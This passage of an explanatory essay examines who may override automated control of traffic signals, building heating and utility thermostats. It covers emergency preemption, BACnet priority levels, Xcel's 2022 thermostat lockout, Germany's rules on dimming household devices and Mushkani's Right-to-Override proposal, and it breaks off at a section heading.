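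Engineers in a traffic centre can control signals over a larger area. If the signals have a working connection, the engineers can switch to another timing plan, lengthen a green or take a group of intersections out of adaptive control. They usually act on camera images, detector data and phone calls. They can't normally repair a tripped intersection remotely, because somebody has to find the fault in the cabinet first.

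The officer can see the people who are waiting but not the queue she may be causing half a mile away, while the engineer can see the queue but not the people. It makes sense for them to talk to each other during a big event. It also makes sense for the traffic centre to record who changed what, since someone with the same access could jam a town's traffic for political reasons.

### Trains, fire engines and buses

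Some vehicles can change the signals as they approach. Preemption interrupts the normal sequence for a train or an emergency vehicle. Priority is milder and mostly serves buses and trams, for example by holding a green light for a few extra seconds. When two requests arrive together, the controller needs a ranking. The *Delaware Administrative Code* recommends this order: trains, boats (at a movable bridge), fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail, then buses. The ranking reflects how important each vehicle is and how hard it is to stop.

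Trains get priority at traffic signals because they can't stop in time. TxDOT's *Traffic Signal Preemption* covers intersections within 250 feet of a level crossing, where a queue at a red light can stretch back over the tracks. The railway's equipment alerts the signal controller when the crossing lights start to flash, or earlier. The controller then gives the queue time to clear the tracks before the train arrives. An engineer who disabled this feature to reduce traffic delays could leave a driver trapped on the tracks.

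Preemption by a fire engine counts as a human override because the crew triggers it, although their decision is about the emergency and not the intersection. FOX 17's *Device changes traffic signals for Plainfield Twp Fire units* describes a Michigan system in which a GPS unit starts searching for signals ahead when the crew switches on the emergency lights. The unit sends a radio request 3,000 to 5,000 feet before the intersection. An engine traveling at 45 miles an hour covers 3,000 feet in about 45 seconds. Cross traffic gets a normal yellow and red before the fire engine gets a green.

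Pedestrians have less protection than drivers. The 2009 MUTCD allowed preemption to cut short the walk signal and the countdown, but not the yellow light. A fire engine can therefore override a limit that adaptive control must follow, and a slow walker may be only halfway across when the countdown disappears. Requesting preemption early reduces this risk because the countdown may have time to finish.

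Detroit began testing such a system in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through* (2026) reports that the trial covers five intersections for 90 days, after which the city will decide whether to expand it. Ulcinaite's *When seconds count* (2026) reported on 25 September that the trial was about 30 days old and cost the city nothing. Fire engines send a wireless signal to the lights, which stay green or turn green as the engines approach. FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit Fire Department uses new tech that turns traffic lights green* reports that the equipment works with the city's existing signals, so expansion would mainly require programming. A chief technology officer on the project said the goal was 90% accuracy. If that means one request in ten may fail, crews still have to slow down and look.

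Coverage of the Detroit trial includes large percentage claims for the technology but cites no study to support them. To produce better evidence from the trial, the fire department would need to compare travel times on the same routes, at similar hours, with the system on and off, and measure the extra delay on side streets. If one preemption makes 20 cross-street drivers wait 30 seconds longer, their combined delay is ten minutes. That delay is easy to justify when it helps a crew reach a cardiac arrest sooner, but harder if most of the calls are false alarms. Because crashes are rare, 90 days may be too short to measure any effect on them with only five intersections and a few trucks.

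The city also decides which crews get this power. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) covers a dispute in Virginia, where ambulance officials argue that the same equipment would help them reach patients and reduce the risk of crashes. Their case seems good, and Delaware ranks the two services equally. Larger schemes will make such choices more important. In Harris County, Texas, emergency service districts plan to upgrade 437 intersections under a 12-year partnership, according to a company press release, *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections* (Baker, 2026).

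### When a resident complains

The only control a resident can operate is the pedestrian button, which just sends the controller a request for a walk signal. To get the timing changed, she has to contact the city, usually by phone or through a website. An engineer can lengthen the countdown at an existing signal on his own judgement, sometimes within days. He can also refuse, and the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) sets no deadline for his answer.

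A request for a new signal follows a more formal route. The Federal Highway Administration's rule, FHWA (2023), made the 11th edition of the MUTCD the national standard from January 2024. *Traffic Control Signal Needs Studies*, chapter 4C of that edition, requires an engineering study of traffic, pedestrians and the physical site before a city installs a permanent signal. The engineer compares the results with nine tests, called warrants. Three cover vehicle volume over different periods, and the others cover pedestrians, school crossings, coordination with nearby signals, crashes, the wider road network and level crossings.

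The pedestrian warrant shows how demanding these tests are. Even on the busiest roads, its four-hour version requires at least 107 people an hour to cross the main street. The engineer may reduce that by up to half where people walk slowly, such as near a home for older people. But the count includes only people who cross, so a dangerous crossing can fail the test partly because residents have become too frightened of the road to go out.

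Engineers have some discretion to decide for or against a signal. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) lets the engineer decide whether to count a main road with one through lane and a left-turn lane as having one lane or two. In the standard eight-hour test, counting two lanes instead of one can raise the required traffic from 500 to 600 vehicles an hour. A site that meets a warrant gets a signal only if the study also finds that a signal would improve matters.

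The study usually takes several weeks to several months. Staff have to count traffic on a representative day, often while school is in session, and the crash warrant requires at least a year of records. Design, funding and construction come afterward. Fire stations can get signals more easily because *Traffic Control Signals for Emergency Vehicle Access*, another chapter of the manual, allows a city to install a signal for emergency vehicles at a site that meets none of the ordinary warrants.

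### Mats Järlström and the yellow light

Most complaints about traffic signals concern one intersection, but Mats Järlström, an Oregon resident with a Swedish degree in electrical engineering, challenged the formula used to time yellow lights across the country. The facts of his dispute with the state come from the court's opinion in *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al.* (Beckerman, 2018).

In May 2013 his wife received a ticket from a red-light camera. He spent three years studying how engineers time yellow lights and concluded that the standard formula made the yellow too short for drivers who have to slow down for a turn. The formula, which dates from a 1960 paper, is meant to give a driver who is just too close to stop comfortably enough time to reach the intersection before the light turns red. On a level road, the minimum yellow is t + V/(2a), where t is the driver's reaction time, V is the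 approach speed and a is the braking rate. At 30 miles an hour (44 feet per second), with a reaction time of one second and braking of 10 feet per second per second, the minimum is 3.2 seconds.

A driver going straight covers the distance at a constant speed. A driver turning left has to cover the same distance while slowing to perhaps 20 miles an hour, so she needs longer. Järlström's version splits her time into two parts after the reaction: (V − E)/a seconds to slow to the turning speed E, and E/2a seconds to cover the remaining distance at that speed. When E equals V, the formula becomes the old one again. ITE gives the results for left turns at an entry speed of 20 miles an hour:

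| Approach speed (miles an hour) | Yellow under the 1960 formula (seconds) | Yellow under the extended formula (seconds) | Difference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

Under the old timing, a driver who did nothing wrong could approach a left turn at 30 miles an hour and enter the intersection 0.7 seconds after the light turned red. ITE notes that the 1960 paper mentioned turning vehicles as a limitation, but the profession's handbook had adopted the basic formula by 1965.

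Järlström wrote to Oregon's engineering board in September 2014 to ask for help with his research. Two days later the board told him that he had broken the law by calling himself an engineer without a state licence. He kept presenting his work, including to the television program *60 Minutes* and to one of the physicists behind the original formula. In November 2016 the board fined him $500 for using the title and for publicly criticizing the formula.

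He sued in April 2017. The next month a judge barred the board from penalising him while the case continued. *Temporary Reprieve* (2017), by his lawyers at the Institute for Justice, records that the state agreed to the order. The board refunded the fine in August. In December 2018 Beckerman ruled that the board had violated his right to free speech, and struck down the ban on unlicensed people calling themselves engineers.

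The ruling left the restrictions on practising engineering in place. Järlström may speak about traffic lights to anyone, but he may not work for a body that sets signal timings unless a licensed engineer reviews the work and takes responsibility for it. That limit seems sensible, because a mistimed yellow light can kill people. But the ruling gives less protection to residents who hire help. Beckerman found that the board's cases against two other critics appeared lawful because clients had engaged them. One had written a memo for a group called Stop the Dump Coalition. Residents who pay an unlicensed expert to check their city's signal timings could therefore put the expert at legal risk.

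ITE acted more slowly than the court. It had begun work on its first recommended practice for yellow times in 2007, years before the ticket, but did not publish the guidance until early 2020, after an appeals hearing in August 2019 to settle the remaining disputes. The guidance includes the extended formula. *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (Brenneis, 2020) credits the new method to Järlström's work.

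Many agencies that run signals did not adopt ITE's guidance. A committee of state traffic engineers asked ITE to withdraw it and advised states to wait for more research. At ITE's 2023 webinar, Georgia's state traffic engineer objected that the new part of the formula had not gone through a ballot or peer review, and that it conflicted with the MUTCD. The manual recommends a yellow of no more than six seconds, while ITE's guidance allows seven. ODOT, the transportation department in Järlström's state, told its engineers to keep using the existing policy.

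The objections are partly fair. The physics is sound if drivers brake as the formula assumes, but nobody had shown that longer yellows reduce crashes, and some drivers may learn to treat a long yellow as extra green. ITE itself called for data on this. A study led by the Federal Highway Administration has so far reviewed the evidence and proposed eight research projects, according to its first report (FHWA). ITE (2025) kept the guidance active in its December list of recommended practices, with an update due when the federal study ends.

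## Who can take control of heating and cooling in a building?

Someone who is cold at home can often turn up the thermostat, while a resident who dislikes the timing of a traffic signal has to persuade an engineer to change it. In a large building, other people and programs also issue heating and cooling commands, and a fixed ranking determines which one takes effect. A utility may also control the thermostat from outside, and the people in the room can't always refuse.

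### Sixteen levels of command

Many large buildings use BACnet, a standard that lets controls from different manufacturers communicate. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains that a timetable, the facility manager and a visiting technician may all send commands to the same piece of equipment. To choose between them, BACnet gives the equipment a priority array, a list of 16 slots ranked from level 1 (highest) to level 16 (lowest). Each person or program writes a command into a slot, and the equipment follows the highest-ranked slot in use.

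Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists the uses of 16 priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands and level 2 for automatic ones. Level 5 protects critical equipment, level 6 enforces minimum running and resting times, and level 8 is for a manual operator, such as the building manager at a screen. The building's designers can assign the other levels, and a command that arrives without a level goes to 16. A person or program releases a level by writing NULL, meaning "no command", and control passes down to the next level in use. If all 16 levels are empty, the equipment takes a preset default value.

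Suppose that a schedule, an optimiser, a building manager and a fire alarm all write to the same ventilation fan one evening:

| Event | Command | Resulting fan speed |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule sets the evening speed | 30% at level 16 | 30% |
| The optimiser responds to stale air | 50% at level 12 | 50% |
| The manager clears paint fumes | 80% at level 8 | 80% |
| The fire alarm stops the fan | 0% at level 2 | 0% |
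| The fire alarm resets | NULL at level 2 | 80% |
| The manager releases the fan | NULL at level 8 | 50% |
| The optimiser releases the fan | NULL at level 12 | 30% |

The manager's command stayed in its slot during the alarm and took effect again afterward. This is convenient if the fumes are still there, but it could surprise a manager who has forgotten the command. A speed of 0% is also different from NULL. If the manager had turned off the fan by writing 0% at level 8, the optimiser and schedule could not have restarted it, even if the air became stale.

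The array is fixed logic and uses no machine learning. An optimiser that writes to it may have learned its strategy from data or may follow a simple formula, but the array handles its commands the same way in either case. The building manager can override an optimiser at level 12, but the same software at level 7 would override her commands. Whether people can override a building's automation therefore depends on how the installer assigned the levels.

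Some values don't have a priority array. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* notes that manufacturers can choose whether to provide one for certain kinds of stored value, and a temperature setpoint is often one of these. Without an array, each new command replaces the one before it. An office worker might raise the setpoint to 22°C at 9:00 and lose the change at 9:15, when the optimiser writes 20°C again.

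### The firefighters' panel

Level 1 is for emergencies. WAGO, which makes building controllers, gives the example of a caretaker using a general switch to control the lights throughout an office complex during a fire.

Firefighters have stronger override powers. The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, requires buildings that use fans to control smoke to have a smoke-control panel for the fire department. The panel shows the state of the fans and dampers (movable plates inside the ducts) and has switches to control them. Commands from this panel override all others in the building, whether automatic or manual.

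The panel can even override devices that protect the building. A smoke detector in a duct normally stops the fan to keep it from blowing smoke onto other floors, but a fire officer who finds smoke filling a stairwell can use the panel to restart the fan and extract the smoke. The building manager can't reverse her decision from his own screen. She could be wrong, since moving air can also feed a fire, but she can see the conditions and is trained to judge them. Letting the manager intervene would probably be worse than an occasional mistake, because the two of them could send opposite commands during a fire.

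### Occupants, managers and landlords

On an ordinary day the building manager has the most control. She sets the heating and cooling schedule and the range within which occupants may adjust their room temperatures. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* states that users can command or release only the priority levels their account privileges allow, so an office worker's account may have no access to the manager's level.

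The manager can also choose whether people in a room can override a central command. *Lighting Control*, a guide to one building-control product, describes central commands that apply to a floor, one renter's space or the whole building. A command at level 8 is permanent, while one at level 13 is temporary, and someone in the room can override it from the wall unit. The guide is about lights, but a manager could divide control of heating in the same way.

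| Person | Can usually change | Usually needs someone else to change |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | The room setpoint, within a few degrees | The timetable and the permitted range |
| Tenant with central heating | The radiator valve | The boiler's temperature and hours |
| Tenant with a separate system | The setpoint and the timetable | The equipment itself |
| Building manager | Timetables, limits and manual commands | Life-safety priorities |
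| Landlord | The equipment and the contracts for running it | Legal minimum standards |

A tenant with central heating can use the radiator valve to control how much of the available heat enters the flat, but the landlord controls how much heat is available. If the landlord's boiler goes into night setback at 10 p.m., opening the valve fully at midnight only lets in more lukewarm water.

The person who agrees to outside control may not be the one who lives with the result. For example, Google's agreement for Rush Hour Rewards, a demand-response scheme for Nest thermostats, requires a participant to hold the home's utility account. A lodger or an elderly parent may spend all day in a house that somebody else enrolled. Google's terms let users override an event just by turning the thermostat, which reduces the problem.

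### Xcel's lockout of 30 August 2022

Xcel Energy ran a voluntary programme in Colorado called AC Rewards, in which it adjusted the thermostats of customers who had signed up. According to CPR News (2022), Xcel had used the programme 35 times in six years, and each time households could override the change before it took effect. On the afternoon of Tuesday 30 August 2022, the utility locked the thermostats without warning.

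The utility Xcel took control of some Colorado customers' thermostats for several hours. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports 22,190 participants in the state, out of 1.5 million Xcel customers. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada when it was about 90°F outside. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79°F.

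Dozens of customers complained on social media, and some said they had measured 88°F (31°C) indoors. A thermostat locked at 78°F would not by itself explain those readings. Xcel may have locked these homes' thermostats at higher temperatures, or their air conditioners may not have kept up with the heat.

The shortage began at Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired unit in Pueblo. An Xcel vice president told CPR News that the unit had a "tube issue" and went down too quickly for the company to give notice. Xcel also cited hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. In response, Xcel's software only sent new setpoints to thermostats and disabled their controls.

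The lock could have replaced only a small part of the lost supply. If it reduced demand by one kilowatt per home, a plausible figure for central air conditioning, the 22,000 homes saved 22 megawatts, or about 3% of Comanche 3's capacity. That saving might still have been useful, because a grid close to its limit may need only a small reduction in demand to avoid rotating outages.

### What the customers had agreed to

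Xcel's main defence was that customers had chosen to take part and accepted money for it. They received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year afterward, which is roughly $4 an event at about six events a year. Emmett Romine, another Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that participants had agreed to give up some control, and that a short period of discomfort helped everybody. A spokeswoman went further in the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’*, saying that customers knew about the emergency lock when they enrolled.

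Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. He also understood an emergency more narrowly, as a danger to "life, limb", such as a massive wildfire. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) concluded from the news reports that customers hadn't really known what they were signing up for.

9NEWS reported that Xcel's website had told customers they could leave an event at any time, except that on rare occasions a system emergency could trigger one they couldn't override. But CPR News found that a public page for the programme advertised it as help on "the hottest summer days" and did not mention equipment failures, so a customer who read that page might not have expected a broken power station to affect her thermostat.

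Xcel can reasonably argue that customers accepted the terms, but its case that they understood them is weak. Customers had been able to override these events for six years, so they had come to expect a choice. Talarico said he could normally override such a message. Xcel's reminder that customers could leave the programme later was little help to people in hot houses that afternoon.

Xcel Energy still offers customers in Colorado $100 and $25. On its current enrolment page, the company promises that they can "opt out of any event, any time", with no exception for emergencies. If the programme's full terms still contain such an exception, this wording would encourage the same misunderstanding as in 2022.

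### California's thermostat without an exit

California had considered making a similar lock compulsory. The California Energy Commission's *2008 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2007), a draft of the state's building rules, would have required a programmable communicating thermostat with most new central heating and cooling systems. Each would have had a radio receiver that the owner could not remove, and utilities could have sent it two kinds of signal.

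In a "price event", when electricity was expensive, the thermostat would by default raise the cooling setpoint or lower the heating setpoint by 4°F. Customers could override this at any time. In an "emergency event", the utility could change the setpoint by any amount, and the thermostat would prevent customers from changing it back. The draft set no maximum temperature for a home during an emergency.

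Arthur Rosenfeld, a member of the commission, defended the plan as a small private sacrifice. According to Grist, he argued that the state could control rotating outages with "a lot less pain to go around" if everyone in the state shared it. His reasoning is sound but limited. A utility short by 20 megawatts could black out about 6,700 homes that use three kilowatts each, or reduce the air conditioning in 20,000 homes by one kilowatt each. Most people would prefer a warm house to one without power.

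Many Californians still objected. TURN (2007), a group that represents residential and small commercial customers, wrote to the commission in December that it had not accurately defined the project. TURN's Mark Toney later spoke of a "Big Brother thermostat program". ACHR News (2008) reported that officials first revised the rule to let customers override the utility. When that did not end the dispute, they dropped the thermostats from the standards.

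In Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Selling the Smart Grid* (2008), the commission's chairman, Jackalyne Pfannenstiel, explained that the commission could require a device in people's homes but had no power to define an emergency, which was up to the state's utilities commission and grid operator. Her commission therefore couldn't reassure customers about when utilities would use the lock. She also said that an override and an on-off switch for the radio had not been enough to relieve people's concerns.

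California later accepted remotely adjustable thermostats on different terms, allowing occupants to override them. Energy Code Ace's *JA5.5 Terminology*, which reproduces part of a later version of the state's code, defines an override as an occupant's decision not to follow a signal or to choose a different setpoint. Southern California Edison, a large utility in the state, also came to favour overrides when it planned to interrupt customers' air conditioning more often for the same payment. The CPUC, the state's utilities commission, recorded Edison's argument that an override switch was "a necessary feature" of the new programme. Edison had a commercial reason to offer the switch, because customers who feel unable to refuse interruptions may leave the programme.

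### Germany's guaranteed minimum

German households cannot opt out of letting the network operator reduce power to certain devices, but the rules limit how much it can cut. The requirement comes from section 14a of the country's energy law, and the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set out how it works in *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen* (2023). It covers private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kilowatts and entered service in 2024 or later. Owners have to take part even if their local network has no shortage of capacity.

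When a local network is at risk of overload, its operator has the right and the duty to reduce, or "dim", the power that these devices draw. The reduction must be suitable and objectively necessary. To establish this, the operator calculates the load on that part of the network using a network model and live measurements, for example minute-by-minute readings from at least 15% of its connections. It must then send the command without delay, normally within five minutes, and treat all participating devices in the area equally. The rule doesn't require machine learning.

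During dimming, each device can normally still draw at least 4.2 kilowatts. A heat pump or air conditioner rated above 11 kilowatts can draw 40% of its rating, or 6 kilowatts for a 15-kilowatt heat pump. Ohra Energie, a local utility, tells customers that the law forbids switching a device off completely.

A household can also have the operator set one limit for all its devices and let its own energy-management system divide the power among them. If none of the heat pumps or air conditioners is rated above 11 kilowatts, the minimum limit is 4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kilowatts, where n is the number of devices and g is a factor that accounts for how rarely they all run at full power together. For a heat pump and a car charger, g is 0.8 and the minimum is 7.56 kilowatts. On a freezing night, the household could give 5 kilowatts to the heat pump and let the car charge slowly on the rest.

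For most detached houses this is a mild restriction. The German energy agency dena (2024) calculates that a typical heat pump for such a house draws between 1.7 and 5.3 kilowatts. The rule does not cover the smaller ones, and the largest would lose about a fifth of its power. The calculation leaves out the electric heating rods that many heat pumps use in severe cold. The rule counts these rods as part of the device, so a house that relies on one could lose much more. The rule also guarantees an amount of power rather than a temperature, so a badly insulated house may get cold on the same power that keeps a modern one warm.

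Owners pay lower network fees in return for taking part, as GdW (2024), the association of German housing companies, explained to landlords. The owner chooses between a limit for each device and one for the whole system. Landlords often own the heat pump in a block of flats, in which case they make this choice for their tenants. Network operators may no longer refuse or delay connecting a heat pump or charger because the local network lacks capacity.

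The rule also gives residents far more information than Xcel's customers had. The operator must tell owners when dimming is under way, publish monthly figures by postcode, including the number of devices affected and the total duration, and keep its records for at least two years. If the operator followed the rule, owners can't hold it liable for most damage, but they can still claim for injury or illness that its negligence caused.

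The consumer federation vzbv (2022) welcomed the main features of an early outline but objected that it put no limit on the hours of dimming per day. The final rule limits dimming to two hours a day only for operators that don't yet have live measurements and have to rely on forecasts. They may use forecasts for at most 24 months in any one area, and not after 2028. Dimming based on live measurements can last as long as the overload does.

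That makes it important for operators to fix the underlying problem. Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), another local utility, describes dimming as a temporary measure until it can expand the network, which is slow and expensive and needs skilled workers who are in short supply. An operator that dims an area and expects to do so again must promptly look for a remedy and publish what it is doing. Over the next few years, the published figures should show whether operators are expanding their networks or relying on dimming.

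### How often people leave

Most people who can leave a demand-response event stay in it. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) used records from 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The override rate was 12.9%, and it depended particularly on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, people's experience of earlier events and how often they normally changed their settings. The average event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours.

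Other studies have found higher override rates. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* (2022) examined a sample of 403 thermostats from a Southern California Edison programme and found that roughly 15% of participants left each event. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports that users overrode 35% of events. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 consultancy report in which up to 30% of households used an override.

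Some of these figures may measure different things. If every household left 13% of events at random, about 75% of households would leave at least once in a season of ten events. The real share is probably lower, because the same households tend to leave repeatedly. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 American households, found that past overrides helped predict future ones. Override rates also varied by housing type and were generally highest in semi-detached homes.

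People change the thermostat quickly when they are uncomfortable. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* modelled data from 27,764 thermostats and found that people who changed the setpoint by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who changed it by 8°F took about 15 minutes. On a very hot day, many households may therefore override a utility's thermostat settings within the first hour, when a utility that has just lost a power station most needs them to use less electricity.

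Most of these records come from ecobee, a thermostat maker whose customers can volunteer their data for research. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that only 13.6% of 112,983 ecobee households had joined the company's demand-response programme, and that about 80% of users were willing to accept a change of 2°F or more. People who sign up presumably mind temperature changes less than people who don't, so overrides might be much more common in a scheme that enrolled everyone but let them opt out. The figures also don't show whether people who didn't override were comfortable, were out, or didn't know how.

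### What an exit costs everyone else

Each household that exits protects itself but reduces the relief for the others on the grid. Estimates of this loss differ. In the sample of 6,389 thermostats, the share of the expected power reduction that overrides cancelled was of the same order as the override rate. In the Edison sample, the 15% who left halved the savings in cooling load. The Edison estimate comes from a model of only 403 thermostats, so it deserves less weight as a general figure.

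A loss that large is possible, though, because a household that leaves an event then uses more power than normal. Its house has warmed up, so the air conditioner runs at full power to cool it down again. Suppose 100 homes each save one kilowatt and 15 of them leave. If those 15 returned to normal use, the total saving would fall from 100 kilowatts to 85. If each instead used two kilowatts more than normal while it cooled down, the saving would fall to 55. In the Edison study, overrides reduced the savings more as events went on, and in the last hour they left cooling load higher than if nobody had taken part.

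Grid planners have to allow for these overrides. The Edison study estimated that they reduced the programme's effective load-carrying capability, the share of its nominal size that planners can treat as reliable capacity, from 34% to 25%. For a programme with a nominal size of 100 megawatts, planners would need to find another 9 megawatts from a power station, a battery or more volunteers. They can estimate the cost of letting people opt out and pay for it in advance.

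The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what Xcel gained by locking the thermostats. If the programme was saving 22 megawatts and 15% of households had left, the saving would have been 3 to 10 megawatts smaller, depending on how hard those households' air conditioners then ran. More households might have left in that heat. Whether the loss would have mattered depends on how close Xcel was to cutting power to whole neighbourhoods, and the statements reporters quoted don't show that.

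Xcel could also have released only the homes that became too hot, by programming thermostats to end the lock at, say, 82°F. Most of the relief to the grid would have continued, and the household at 88°F would have got its air conditioning back without asking. A fixed limit would not protect someone whose illness makes 79°F dangerous, or whose bedroom is much hotter than the hallway where the thermostat hangs, so those people would still need a way to override the lock themselves.

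## What would a right to override for residents look like?

A thermostat that unlocks at 82°F protects people from one harm that its programmer foresaw. Against most other harms, residents depend on an engineer, a utility or a landlord to act for them. In a September 2025 preprint, Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, proposes a Right-to-Override (R2O), which would let a city official or a civic board pause an automated system that harms residents. He counts any rule that turns measurements into actions as a controller, so the proposal covers timetables and fixed formulas as well as machine learning.

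### Three levels of pause

R2O gives the power to pause a system to three parties, each with its own grounds and time limit:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | Designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service quality is past its threshold | 72 hours |
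| 3. Civic board hold | Standing board with community members | Harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

Level 1 mostly restates a power that duty engineers already have, and adds a requirement to log and review each use. Level 2 gives the power to an official whom Mushkani calls the municipal controller (a person, not a device). Level 3 departs most from current practice, because residents have no role in a grid control room or a traffic centre. A hold at this level requires public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

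Four hours is long enough to cover the evening rush when signals are faulty, and 30 days gives engineers time to rewrite and test the timings. But Mushkani doesn't say whether the board may renew a hold. If it can, a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, much as the Department of Energy kept the Campbell coal plant open 90 days at a time. Without renewals, an operator that disagrees with the board can wait a month and switch the controller back on.

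### What a resident could ask for

Despite its name, the proposal lets residents request overrides but not carry them out. The first of its five policy articles allows any resident to file a request, but reserves Level 2 for the official and Level 3 for the board. The second requires every override to cite a monitor, a measured sign of harm, that has passed its agreed threshold. At Level 1, engineers may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The third article permits only previously tested fallbacks. The fourth requires a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report for each override, and the fifth requires the board to review the scheme periodically and publish annual statistics.

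The official may pause the adaptive controller if a resident complains that she waits too long for the walk signal and the city's figures put the median wait above its threshold. But if a slow walker complains that the countdown ends six seconds before she can finish crossing, there may be no monitor for the official to cite, and her request then fails however good her reasons are. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends a more open approach to automated government decisions, in which people can present relevant factors that the automated process left out. R2O could adopt this by letting the board act on a well-documented harm that no monitor covers.

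The policy sets no deadline for answering a request, requires no reasons for a refusal, and provides no appeal. These gaps would probably matter more to residents than the exact length of the pauses, because an official who never replies has in effect refused. The policy also applies only to systems that a city runs or contracts for, so it probably would not have covered the thermostats that Xcel locked.

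### Four monitors

The first monitor is the disparity ratio. It compares how much one group loses, relative to its demand, with the same figure for everyone else:

D = (group's loss ÷ group's demand) ÷ (others' loss ÷ others' demand)

Suppose older tenants want 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and lose 30, while everyone else wants 300 and loses 60. The tenants lose 30% and the others 20%, a ratio of 1.5. This is above Mushkani's default threshold of 1.2, so it would trigger an override.

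The ratio can hide differences among "everyone else". An operator could lower the ratio for customers with medical needs by cutting off a poor district more often, and the monitor would show only an improvement. A city would need to calculate the ratio separately for each group it worries about.

The second monitor tracks the predicted rate of hazards, with a default threshold of 0.0001 an hour, or one dangerous event in about 14 months of continuous running. Mushkani doesn't specify whether this threshold applies to a single junction or a whole network. If it applies to each junction, a city with 500 junctions just under the limit would have a dangerous event about every 20 hours.

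The third monitor counts the minutes each day that a group loses access to something, for example because a lift has no power. Its default threshold is 30 minutes. The fourth is an index of service quality, and its threshold depends on what the operator has agreed to deliver.

Mushkani calls these numbers illustrative and wants each city to choose its own through public deliberation. A steering group advised him on what to measure. It included city staff who work on traffic, public buildings and electricity, and leaders of organisations for older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing. The group tried out the escalation rules in tabletop exercises but did not endorse any of the thresholds. The preprint gives no evidence for choosing 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.5, and a city might struggle to measure the ratio accurately enough to tell these values apart.

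### An automatic gate

Mushkani turns the thresholds into a short algorithm that runs alongside the normal controller. At each step it calculates the controller's next action, updates the monitors and compares them with their thresholds. If they are all within bounds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm looks up the right level, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to the fallback. It then starts a timer and a review.

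After a breach, the system switches to the fallback without human involvement. This conflicts with the first policy article, under which Levels 2 and 3 require a decision by the official or the board. It also makes the switch more like a train preempting a traffic signal than a human override.

An automatic switch may be the right design for load shedding, because an official could hardly study a disparity ratio in the minutes a dispatcher has. But residents would then exert their influence by choosing the thresholds and fallbacks months earlier, as with the grid's relays. The official and the board would have little to do until after the load was shed.

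The algorithm also lacks a clear rule for returning to normal control. Once the fallback starts to work, pedestrians wait less and the monitor's reading drops below its threshold. Read literally, the algorithm would then restore the normal controller, waits would rise again, and the signals could keep switching between the two modes. Mushkani may intend the timer to prevent this by holding the fallback for a set period, but the algorithm contains no such step. A safer rule would keep the fallback running until the official approves the return, which would also give them a real decision to make.

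Cities would store the thresholds, time limits and fallbacks in the same version-controlled files as the software. If a manager raised the disparity threshold from 1.2 to 1.5, the change would leave a record and go through the usual software tests. This is a sensible precaution against anyone quietly weakening the protection, provided people outside the operator can read the record.

### Testing the fallbacks in advance

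The fallbacks run simpler controls and also protect particular groups. Rotating power cuts have a limit on how unevenly they can fall, and they spare the lines that serve clinics and lifts. Buildings stop using the night setback whenever vulnerable people are inside, and traffic signals give buses priority on chosen routes.

Mushkani's Deliberative Audit Method is a series of checks on the controller, the monitors and these fallbacks. Before a system goes live, the city and the operator agree on roles and which services to protect. They replay past operating logs over a map of the city to see which neighbourhoods a setting would hurt. The controller then runs in shadow mode, calculating its actions without carrying them out. Next, community organisations and operators rehearse an incident around a table and settle the escalation rules. Finally, the city decides whether to approve the system,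 and the approval can be temporary. The worksheet for this stage records dissent as well as agreement.

Shadow mode is a good test of sensors, alarms and calculations, but it can't fully reveal the harm a controller would cause. If a new signal controller would have given the main road ten more seconds of green, the pedestrians crossing it still waited only as long as the old controller made them. Someone has to estimate the extra wait with a model, which may be wrong about how drivers and pedestrians respond.

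After an incident, staff fill in a second worksheet. They record which monitor crossed its threshold, which fallback ran and for how long, and whom it affected. They look for causes in the technology, the organisation and the data, and track each repair until it is finished. The review is "blameless", meaning that its purpose is not to punish anyone. This encourages staff to be honest about mistakes, but residents who have spent two days without power may reasonably want someone to be held accountable.

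The steering group's sessions followed the early steps of this method, using synthetic maps and data. Mushkani doesn't report how many people took part, what they disagreed about or whether a walkthrough caught a fault that engineers had missed. The method is a reasonable checklist, but there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

### The load-shedding simulation

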